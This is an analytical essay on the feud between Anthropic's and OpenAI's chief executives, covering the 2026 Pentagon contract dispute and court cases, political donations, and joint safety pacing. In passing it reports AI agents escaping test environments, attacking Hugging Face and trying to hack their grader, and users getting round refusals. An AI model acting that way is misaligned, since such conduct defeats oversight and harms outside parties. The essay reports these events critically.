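From the 1960s and 1970s the tobacco industry sold its own healthy alternative, "light" and low-tar cigarettes, to smokers who were worried about cancer. The tar figures came from a machine that puffed every cigarette in the same way. Manufacturers lowered the figures partly by piercing small holes in the filter, so that air diluted the smoke. But to get their nicotine, smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers, drew harder, or smoked more, none of which the machine did. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the new designs had made smokers healthier. Many people who might otherwise have quit had switched to light brands.

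Safety benchmarks resemble the smoking machine in that they test every model with the same questions, while real users do as they please. A model may refuse a direct request for help with a weapon but provide that help after three weeks of conversation. The Future of Life Institute says people should treat benchmark results as a floor, and quotes a reviewer who called the Institute's own harms section "not a fully representative assessment".

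Users of AI may also compensate as smokers did, by trusting a safer model with more tasks. Suppose Claude goes wrong half as often as a rival on each task, but its reputation leads people to give it three times as many tasks without supervision. It would then cause 50% more accidents in total. To show that this isn't happening, Anthropic would have to publish both the number of serious mishaps per thousand hours of unsupervised work and the number of hours, because the rate alone doesn't reveal the total, just as the tar figure on a cigarette packet didn't reveal how much tar a smoker inhaled.

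Anthropic's case differs from the tobacco case in two ways. Anyone who doubts Anthropic can buy access to Claude and attack it the same day, as FAR.AI did, whereas it took decades of deaths to expose low-tar cigarettes. Anthropic also publishes results that embarrass it, including its finding that a competitor's model was at least as well aligned as its own. By contrast, Judge Kessler found that the makers of light cigarettes knew how smokers compensated and concealed this.

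Her evidence came from the companies' own files, long after the harm was done. Outside evaluators with an employee's access could make that comparison at Anthropic now, checking what the staff know against what the company tells the public. They have already shown some independence. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. Evaluators will be more convincing if they can publish a finding Anthropic would rather keep quiet in the week before a big release.

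The hardest part of the smoking comparison to answer concerns smokers who switched to a supposedly healthier cigarette instead of quitting. Amodei says that many of his recruits came because of Anthropic's responsible practices. If most of them would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, Anthropic has moved them to a somewhat more careful employer. If they would have stayed out of the industry, it has persuaded some of the people most worried about the race to join it. Anthropic could learn a lot about this by asking them.

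## The charges over the Pentagon contract and political money

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for everything the law allows. It objected to two uses, and the government cut the company off. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract the same day, and within hours Amodei wrote the Slack post in which he called OpenAI "mendacious".

### Two exceptions

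Until then Anthropic had been an eager military supplier. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived* says Claude reportedly played some part in the American operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

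Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that existing law wasn't written with AI in mind. For instance, an agency can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and people used to be protected because nobody had the staff to go through it all.

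The Pentagon replied that deciding what is legal is its job and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's position to telling the military it couldn't fly a certain aircraft on a certain mission. He had a point about who should run a war, but as Platformer objects, there are essentially no federal laws on military AI, so "all lawful use" permits almost anything. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

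Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage American systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable. On Thursday Anthropic turned down what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, Fortune (2026) reported.

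At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some agencies six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

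Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. They have gone in opposite directions.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The government relied on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left them arguing that the government couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin called this unlawful retaliation for speech. She also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge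 blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The other case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make operations fail. That doesn't quite contradict Lin's finding, because a model can refuse an order because of its training without anyone at Anthropic intervening. But the two courts do disagree about whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its opinions.

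On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the rest of the government can use it.

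Some in the government still wanted to work with Anthropic. On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, and Amodei had talks at the White House that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Lin thought these dealings were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

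### What OpenAI signed

On Thursday 26 February, the day before the deadline, Altman told his staff that he would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). On Friday he announced a deal for classified work. The next day OpenAI published some of its wording, and on Monday 2 March it added two clauses on surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, includes both versions.

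| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's first terms | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | The same |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as existing laws define it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where law or policy requires human control | The same |
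| Enforcement | Contract only; Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude | OpenAI runs its own filters, in the cloud, with cleared staff involved | The same |

Anthropic's limits were stricter on paper because they didn't depend on what the law forbade. But OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and this seems right when it comes to enforcement. Lin's order describes Anthropic's policy as "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Looser limits may protect people better if the seller can check that the buyer follows them.

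The comparison also makes the Pentagon's stated fear look odd. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which couldn't interfere with its model, and signed with OpenAI, which keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update them while the system is in use. If the worry was that a supplier might interrupt an operation, OpenAI was better able to do so.

### The post, claim by claim

Amodei's post was about 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees. The Information published it on 4 March, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* summarises it at length. He wrote it on the Friday, before OpenAI had released any contract language, so he was judging the deal from the announcement and his own talks with the Pentagon, though he guessed well on several points.

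Amodei charged that OpenAI's safeguards were mostly for show, guessing that they were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He argued that a model lacks information about whether a human is supervising it or whether the data it is given came from Americans, and that users can often get round a refusal by lying about the data. These limits apply to language models in general, so by the same reasoning the filters on Anthropic's own military models would rate no better. OpenAI answers that its engineers and filters also monitor the model, but how much they can catch in classified work is hard to say. Days after the signing, Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated".

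Amodei pointed out that the requirement for a human in the loop on autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy from the Biden years, which Hegseth could rewrite alone. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes wouldn't matter. The published text only partly supports this. It cites a weapons directive by its date, January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", with no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could read it as whatever the policy is at the time.

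OpenAI also says that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself, and that its contract covers only the cloud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud networks can run automated decision-making too, though they are easier to control or cut off. A drone with a good data link could use a model running in the cloud.

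**The deal left room for surveillance.** Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about "analysis of bulk acquired data". This was the use Anthropic feared most, and he found the request "very suspicious". OpenAI's first terms had no clause on bought data, but it added one after protests from the public and its own staff. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reported. Amodei was right about the gap, and OpenAI was too confident when it wrote on 28 February that mass surveillance under the contract "cannot happen".

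But the amendment also weakens his suspicion. Within three days, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a clause much like the one it had reportedly asked Anthropic to delete. Perhaps the Pentagon had never been determined to analyse bulk data and mainly wanted Anthropic to back down, which would fit Lin's ruling. Or it may have conceded less than it seems. The new clause forbids surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", and lawyers told the Financial Times that this could leave room for collecting Americans' data incidentally. The promise to keep the NSA out is weaker still, because OpenAI says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" it, and it doesn't appear in either of the two clauses OpenAI published.

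Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal* quotes Amodei as saying that the main reason OpenAI signed was to placate its employees, while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses". Altman certainly had his staff in mind. Employees at rival laboratories had been signing open letters in support of Anthropic, and he wrote to his own staff about red lines the day before he signed. But a company can want to keep its employees happy and also care about abuses, and Amodei was under the same pressure. By the following week, Reuters reported, he could no longer give in without alienating the employees and customers who had rallied to him.

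Amodei accused Altman of helping the government to punish Anthropic by "undercutting our public support" while posing as a peacemaker. Altman's actions could plausibly have had that effect, since a government can more easily drop a supplier when it has a replacement. But OpenAI's conduct gives reason to doubt that he intended it. OpenAI wrote on 28 February that it had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and had asked it to offer the same terms to every laboratory. LaRossa said publicly that OpenAI was working to get the designation removed. Some OpenAI employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

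**Amodei claimed the administration was punishing Anthropic for its politics.** He wrote that its real reasons were that Anthropic hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported regulation and had "held our red lines with integrity". Lin's ruling supports a version of this, since she found that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. But she didn't mention donations in explaining that finding, and the appeals court rejects the whole idea. Michael says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon could phone them for permission to make an exception to the red lines. That would make the lines more flexible than Amodei's post implies, although Anthropic would still have made the decision.

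The remaining charge is dishonesty, which Amodei made with the words "mendacious" and "straight up lies". It most obviously applies to Altman's claim to share Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI does list the same two, plus a third against automated decisions such as social credit scores. But it signed a contract that at first secured them only as far as existing law and policy did. An employee who read Altman's memo on Thursday would have expected more, so the claim was misleading, and perhaps wishful, but the published record doesn't show that Altman knew it was false. Amodei relied instead on past experience, writing of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". His memories of 2019 gave him reasons to read the worst into the claim, but readers who don't share them need more evidence.

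### What each man took back

Altman admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he changed it. His admission and the change address the criticism of the contract better than the charge of lying.

Amodei apologised on 5 March, the day after the leak. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had put off several people who were broadly on Anthropic's side in the dispute. Their reaction is understandable, since he had also described OpenAI's employees as "sort of a gullible bunch", owing to "selection effects". Michael, who two days earlier had thought a deal was very close, then announced on X that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. The leak may have prevented a deal, though Hegseth had already signed the designation by then, and the talks might have failed anyway.

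Amodei's apology for the message did not amount to withdrawing its allegations. His Bloomberg interview three months later showed that he still had a low opinion of Altman, though he seems to have stopped saying such things about him by name.

### "Evil"

Two reports describe Amodei using this word, more than two years apart. The later one, in the article that To Vima republished, is about Brockman's $25 million gift to a pro-Trump super PAC. The money came from Brockman and his wife, not from OpenAI, so the phrase "OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot" in the Slack post is imprecise. Altman had also given $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund.

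Brockman has said that he and his wife started giving to support constructive dialogue between the government and technology companies, and policies that help American innovation. He told WIRED early in 2026 that the donations served OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. His reasoning is understandable, since the people who build AGI will need the president to listen to them if it arrives during this presidency. But a super PAC can't support only the part of a president's programme that its donor likes. According to a lawsuit by three labour unions that Platformer describes, the same administration uses AI to scan visa holders' social media posts for views it dislikes. Amodei considers surveillance one of the worst dangers of AI, so he could well see paying to keep that government in power as evil, whatever the donor intended.

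Anthropic also spends money on political influence, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, an opposing super PAC whose funders include Brockman, is against strict regulation. Platformer reported that the two camps had raised $265 million for the 2026 elections by late February, most of it on the side against regulation.

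Brockman and Anthropic gave similar sums, and each could benefit the giver's business. Anthropic's money goes to politicians who agree with it on one issue, while Brockman's $25 million supports one politician on every issue. That is a reason to prefer Anthropic's way of spending, but it doesn't justify the word "evil" unless someone already thinks the administration is evil. Anyone who does might also ask why Anthropic worked so hard to remain its supplier. The Washington Post reported that in early March, in the middle of the dispute, the American military was using Claude to help pick targets in Iran.

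Amodei had already used the word "evil" in November 2023, about Altman and OpenAI as a whole, in the Slack message that a communications executive asked him to delete. There was no Pentagon contract or gift to Trump then, so his opinion can't have started with either. The earlier accusation was also much bigger, because calling a whole company evil implies that nobody should work there, while a decent person can still make one evil donation. Half a year later, Anthropic hired Jan Leike from OpenAI to lead safety research.

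### Hitler, Stalin and a data centre

Amodei compared the two sides of the Altman–Musk lawsuit to Hitler and Stalin. Hagey doesn't report which man was which, but either way the comparison means that an onlooker has no side to cheer for. It also implies that both men want total control and that neither can be trusted with it. Taken literally, the comparison is absurd, because the dispute was about the legal structure of a nonprofit and involved no deaths.

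Musk and OpenAI did accuse each other of something like that. OpenAI says its talks with Musk about a for-profit company fell through in 2017 because it wouldn't give him absolute control. Musk says Altman and Brockman took a charity and made it their own. They also argued about the $38 million he had donated. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's complaint that Musk took a tax deduction for the money and now wanted the court to treat it as an investment.

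The trial ended in May 2026 with a victory for OpenAI. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. This spared OpenAI a forced restructuring but left open the main question of whether Altman had betrayed the nonprofit.

While the trial was still going on, Anthropic became a customer of Elon Musk. Fortune reported in a headline on 8 May that the company was "renting Elon Musk’s data center to cope" with its growth. Musk, who had called Anthropic misanthropic only months earlier, wrote that he had met its senior people and that none of them had set off his "evil detector".

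The comparison itself includes a precedent for working with Musk, since Churchill allied himself with Stalin because he needed the help. Anthropic was very short of computing power, and Musk had some to spare. But someone who meant the comparison sincerely would worry about paying Musk and depending on him for the machines that run Claude. Amodei was most likely exaggerating for effect, and the remark, which the Journal later printed, was probably a joke.

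### Two thousand readers

The Information contrasted Amodei's composure in public, while Michael was calling him a liar with a "God-complex", with how he wrote to his staff. The Slack post may have exaggerated his real views, although people do speak more freely among colleagues and no lawyer seems to have gone over it. He was writing to the whole company as its chief executive. That Friday his employees had just seen the president threaten their firm with criminal consequences, and they needed a reason to stay. A leader in that position will tend to describe the enemy as worse and the cause as purer than he would in private.

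Amodei stated an aim of this kind in the post. He wrote that the public already saw Anthropic as "the heroes", and that his main concern was to make sure Altman's account didn't work on OpenAI's employees, the people both companies try to recruit.

One test of whether Amodei believed what he said, or was only rallying supporters, is whether he expressed the same opinion in private or acted on it to his own disadvantage. His distrust of Altman passes easily, because it is in his private notes from OpenAI and he gave up a senior job there partly because of it. His objection to surveillance and autonomous weapons also passes, since Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. The stand also won Anthropic customers, and Claude briefly topped Apple's download chart, but he could hardly have counted on that beforehand. The remark about Hitler and Stalin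 fails because Anthropic did business with Musk as soon as it was useful. The claim that OpenAI's staff are gullible also fails, because Amodei has spent years hiring them.

He should also have expected the post to leak. If each of 2,000 readers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing a message to a journalist, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. An internal message sent to that many people is likely to become public soon, and it is worse than an ordinary public statement because outsiders read it as a confession.

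Michael cited the leaked post in a sworn declaration on 17 March, and the government's lawyers relied on it in court to defend the designation. Lin pointed out that the published article was dated 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed, and that nothing suggested the Pentagon had known of the post earlier. The post would have been much stronger evidence for the government if someone at Anthropic had leaked it over the weekend, before Hegseth signed.

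## Whether the feud changes how AI is built

Amodei's leaked post may have cost Anthropic a deal with the Pentagon. The headline of the Journal report makes a much bigger claim, that the feud is "Shaping the Future of AI". Spelled out as an argument, the claim would run roughly like this:

1. The two men's dislike of each other makes their companies race harder than they otherwise would.
2. It also stops the companies from cooperating on safety.
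3. These companies have a large influence on how fast AI improves and how safe it is.
4. So the feud alters the course of AI.

The third premise is easy to accept, but the first two are harder, because companies that sell the same thing to the same customers will race each other and keep secrets no matter who runs them.

### Dislike and competition

Competition is enough to explain any decision that a chief executive with no feelings about his rival would also have made for money, so poaching a rival's engineers or rushing out a product before him is no evidence of a feud. Enmity explains only other decisions, such as giving something up to hurt the other man or turning down a profitable deal because he is on the other side of it.

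Dislike should also affect small decisions more than large ones. Dealing with a man you despise is irritating and hurts your pride, probably about as much whatever the subject. So you might refuse him a courtesy that gains you nothing but still work with him to prevent a disaster.

### Two weeks in 2022

The best evidence that the rivalry sped up AI development comes from a Reuters investigation, published on 11 June 2026 and carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters concludes that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry.

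OpenAI must have had most of the pieces already, because nobody builds a chatbot from nothing in two weeks. The rumour brought the launch forward, perhaps by a few weeks or perhaps by many months. Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023, so OpenAI had more time than it thought. The hurry may also help explain why, as Toner later complained, OpenAI's directors got no warning of the launch.

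None of this required Altman to dislike Amodei, since most founders who hear that a competitor is about to launch a similar product will try to launch first. A rumour about Amodei's start-up may have alarmed OpenAI more than one about a stranger's, because he had led the work on GPT-3 and OpenAI knew he could build a good chatbot.

### The race to list

Reuters found the same urgency in the companies' plans to go public. As late as May 2026, many advisers expected OpenAI to file first, and OpenAI had told some investors it was aiming for a listing as early as September. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June, and OpenAI followed a week later. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers about the other's plans, and some banks that worked for both set up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

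ARY News' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also describes a dispute over accounting. Anthropic counts everything a customer pays as revenue, including the part that later goes to partners such as Amazon and Google. OpenAI counts only what remains after Microsoft's share. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $20, revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's. In April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in a memo that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic replied that it follows established practice, because it is the seller and its partners are only distribution channels.

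Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the companies had a commercial reason to hurry, because the first to list would get to set the pattern for how AI developers report their finances, in a way that suited its own method. They would have wanted that advantage even if their leaders were friends. Dresser was also trying to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth, according to two of Reuters' sources, as a sales chief would if any competitor were winning.

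Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters, "It's all-out war between these guys." His example was that whenever Anthropic releases a model, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. But competitors behave this way in most fast-moving markets, because a company that didn't respond to a better model would lose customers. Reuters calls the tension between the two men "the driving force" of the AI revolution, but its examples show only that the companies watch each other closely and hurry to respond.

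OpenAI then dropped out of the race to go public, saying in September that it would not list in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). That decision would have been hard for Altman if he were set on beating Amodei at any cost, but OpenAI also had other reasons to wait, since it had security trouble and a stronger competitor.

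### New Delhi

Amodei and Altman's refusal to join hands at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February is a much purer case of enmity. Neither had anything to gain by making a scene in front of their host. Competition doesn't explain it, because rivals often shake hands in front of cameras.

But the refusal didn't block anything either, since no agreement on testing or security depended on it. The most likely harm is indirect. A government official who watched the scene could reasonably have concluded that these companies would never agree on anything and that asking them to was pointless, though they did agree on something seven months later.

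### Twelve days in September

Earlier signs suggested that the feud had limits. In February, OpenAI asked the government not to blacklist Anthropic, although it took the Pentagon contract itself. In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a controlled environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. The aftermath was a better test of those limits, because Amodei could have used the accident to support what he had said about OpenAI.

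On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which, he wrote, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

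However, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as OpenAI's failure alone. He said that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if this one had happened to it. His tone was very different from that of his February Slack post.

His plan had three steps:

- **Evaluators.** Each company gives a team of outsiders lasting access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
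- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever others did. Altman answered the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would let evaluators in too, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." (He was also renting Anthropic a great deal of computing power.)

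On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That is strong evidence against the second premise, because Amodei and Altman hadn't made up. Several people told Roose that the two men still despised each other, according to 龙, who summarised the account late that month.

On 23 September both men addressed the UN Security Council, Altman in the chamber in New York and Amodei by video. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that beating other companies "is not a reason to make rash decisions". He asked for international standards, quick and accurate reports of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei said that managing the risks was bigger than any one company, but he also told the council that Anthropic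 believed it had the best safety record in the industry.

The two men were also together in opposing Trump, who had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the United States rejected any global attempt to regulate AI. He called such efforts a "globalist" plot, according to 杨 in *OpenAI与Anthropic联袂呼吁AI放缓与国际协调，与特朗普立场分歧*.

### An agreement for people who don't trust each other

Distrust can do more harm here than dislike, which makes meetings unpleasant. Distrust can make an agreement worthless, which is a more serious problem when the stakes are higher.

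Suppose slowing down together is worth 6 to Anthropic, and slowing down alone while OpenAI carries on in secret is worth −4. If Amodei thinks OpenAI will keep its word with probability *p*, the agreement is worth having when 6*p* is more than 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%. He would sign if he put Altman's reliability at 80%, but at 30% he would refuse, and both companies would lose a deal that was good for them.

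Outside evaluators can make a deal to slow down workable, because a company that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any such commitment and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He may have had OpenAI in mind or just human nature, but the plan is consistent with his low trust in his main rival's promises.

He also drew a comparison with the Cold War, when treaties capped the number of missiles while each side kept its deterrent. The example suggests that enemies can cooperate. The American and Soviet governments disliked each other far more than any two chief executives do, and had thousands of warheads pointed at each other. They still signed, because each could check most of what the other did and neither wanted a nuclear war.

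### What they promised and what they did

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Promised on 12 September; working with them by November | Promised the same day |
| Slower development | Delayed its next big training run in November | Slowed work on its Astra model in August; paused training again in late September |
| New models | Released one within days of the call to slow down | The same |
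| Share sale | Went ahead in November | Postponed beyond 2026 |

The releases are less at odds with Amodei's essay than they look. He wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, and a company can sell a finished model while taking more care with the next one. Still, investors and customers could see little sign of a slowdown that September. One of Anthropic's new models, Claude Opus 5.5, was nearly as capable as the company's stronger Fable 5.1 and cost about 40% less.

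Fortune reported that OpenAI's second pause came after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment, so that accident explains the pause better than the agreement does. Anthropic decided on its own to delay. Both companies have slowed down at times, but neither step was a joint limit on speed, the part of Amodei's plan that depends on cooperation.

The Associated Press listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and Trump as obstacles to a joint limit, but didn't mention the feud. Trump's own solution was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which six companies signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as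 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give them legal force.

Brockman represented OpenAI at the meeting and Amodei represented Anthropic, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Amodei had criticized Brockman and his gift to Trump's super PAC, but he met with Brockman and Trump when there was something to gain.

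By November Amodei had moved on to legislation, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing at the frontier. He also welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting incidents. A law would solve the problem of trust more thoroughly than evaluators could, because OpenAI would have to obey it whatever Altman had promised.

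### Whose interests it serves

Sceptics think the September agreement was good business for both companies. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was about to sell shares and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own supervision (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026).

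The suspicion is reasonable. Whoever leads when everyone slows down keeps the lead for longer, and even the company in second place saves money. If two companies each spend $10 billion on a race and end up level, each would have been $5 billion better off had both spent half as much. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but someone recruiting companies into a cartel could make the same promise.

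Amodei's evaluators would be useful for safety even if his motives were entirely commercial. It is also not obvious that OpenAI would gain from a plan that keeps Anthropic in front. But if the sceptics are right, the feud matters even less than the headline suggests, because Altman and Amodei cooperated as soon as it was profitable, even though they despise each other.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed a class action over this suspicion on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which they say breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They allege that subscribers get a worse product than they would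 have if the companies had kept racing.

The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It relies on what the executives said in public, in this order:

- On 12 September, Amodei proposed coordination and wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law.
- On 14 September, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation.
- On 15 September, Lehane confirmed the weeks of joint work.

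The plaintiffs treat the first statement as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. They argue that asking for an exemption showed the companies knew the risk, and that going ahead without one showed intent. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't claim the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules.

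Good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members because, the society argued, cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court left it to Congress to decide whether competition was too dangerous. But the plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, since companies that slow down independently break no law. Saying "I agree with Dario" in public expresses an opinion and doesn't commit anyone to a speed. Both companies also released models within days, which will make it harder to show that subscribers lost anything.

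The suit alleges the opposite of the second premise. Hagey's headline fits the idea that Amodei and Altman can't work together, but the plaintiffs complain that they work together too closely. Antitrust law also discourages the private contact that cooperation on safety needs, and it would do so even if the two men got along.

### A secret in common

The clearest case of cooperation came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the public was not in immediate danger and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand attack by quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies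 promised to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to strengthen safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Each company published its own copy, with its own name first in the title and opening sentence. The text shows almost no other sign of the feud.

The statement leaves out the methods and the exact dates of discovery, presumably for security. Without the dates, neither company can publicly claim to have been first. Both gave up credit that would have impressed investors, although they have eagerly advertised other mathematical results and their leaders fought over credit for a charter and a podcast in 2018 and 2019.

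The companies had very strong reasons to cooperate. Each knew, at least by the end, that the other held the same dangerous knowledge, and a careless word from either could have helped criminals and embarrassed both. The government also acted as an intermediary. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the government issued its own statement as part of the same effort to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The episode shows that the companies can cooperate when the stakes are high and a third party brings them together. It is weaker evidence about whether an OpenAI engineer who notices something odd during ordinary work would call a counterpart at Anthropic.

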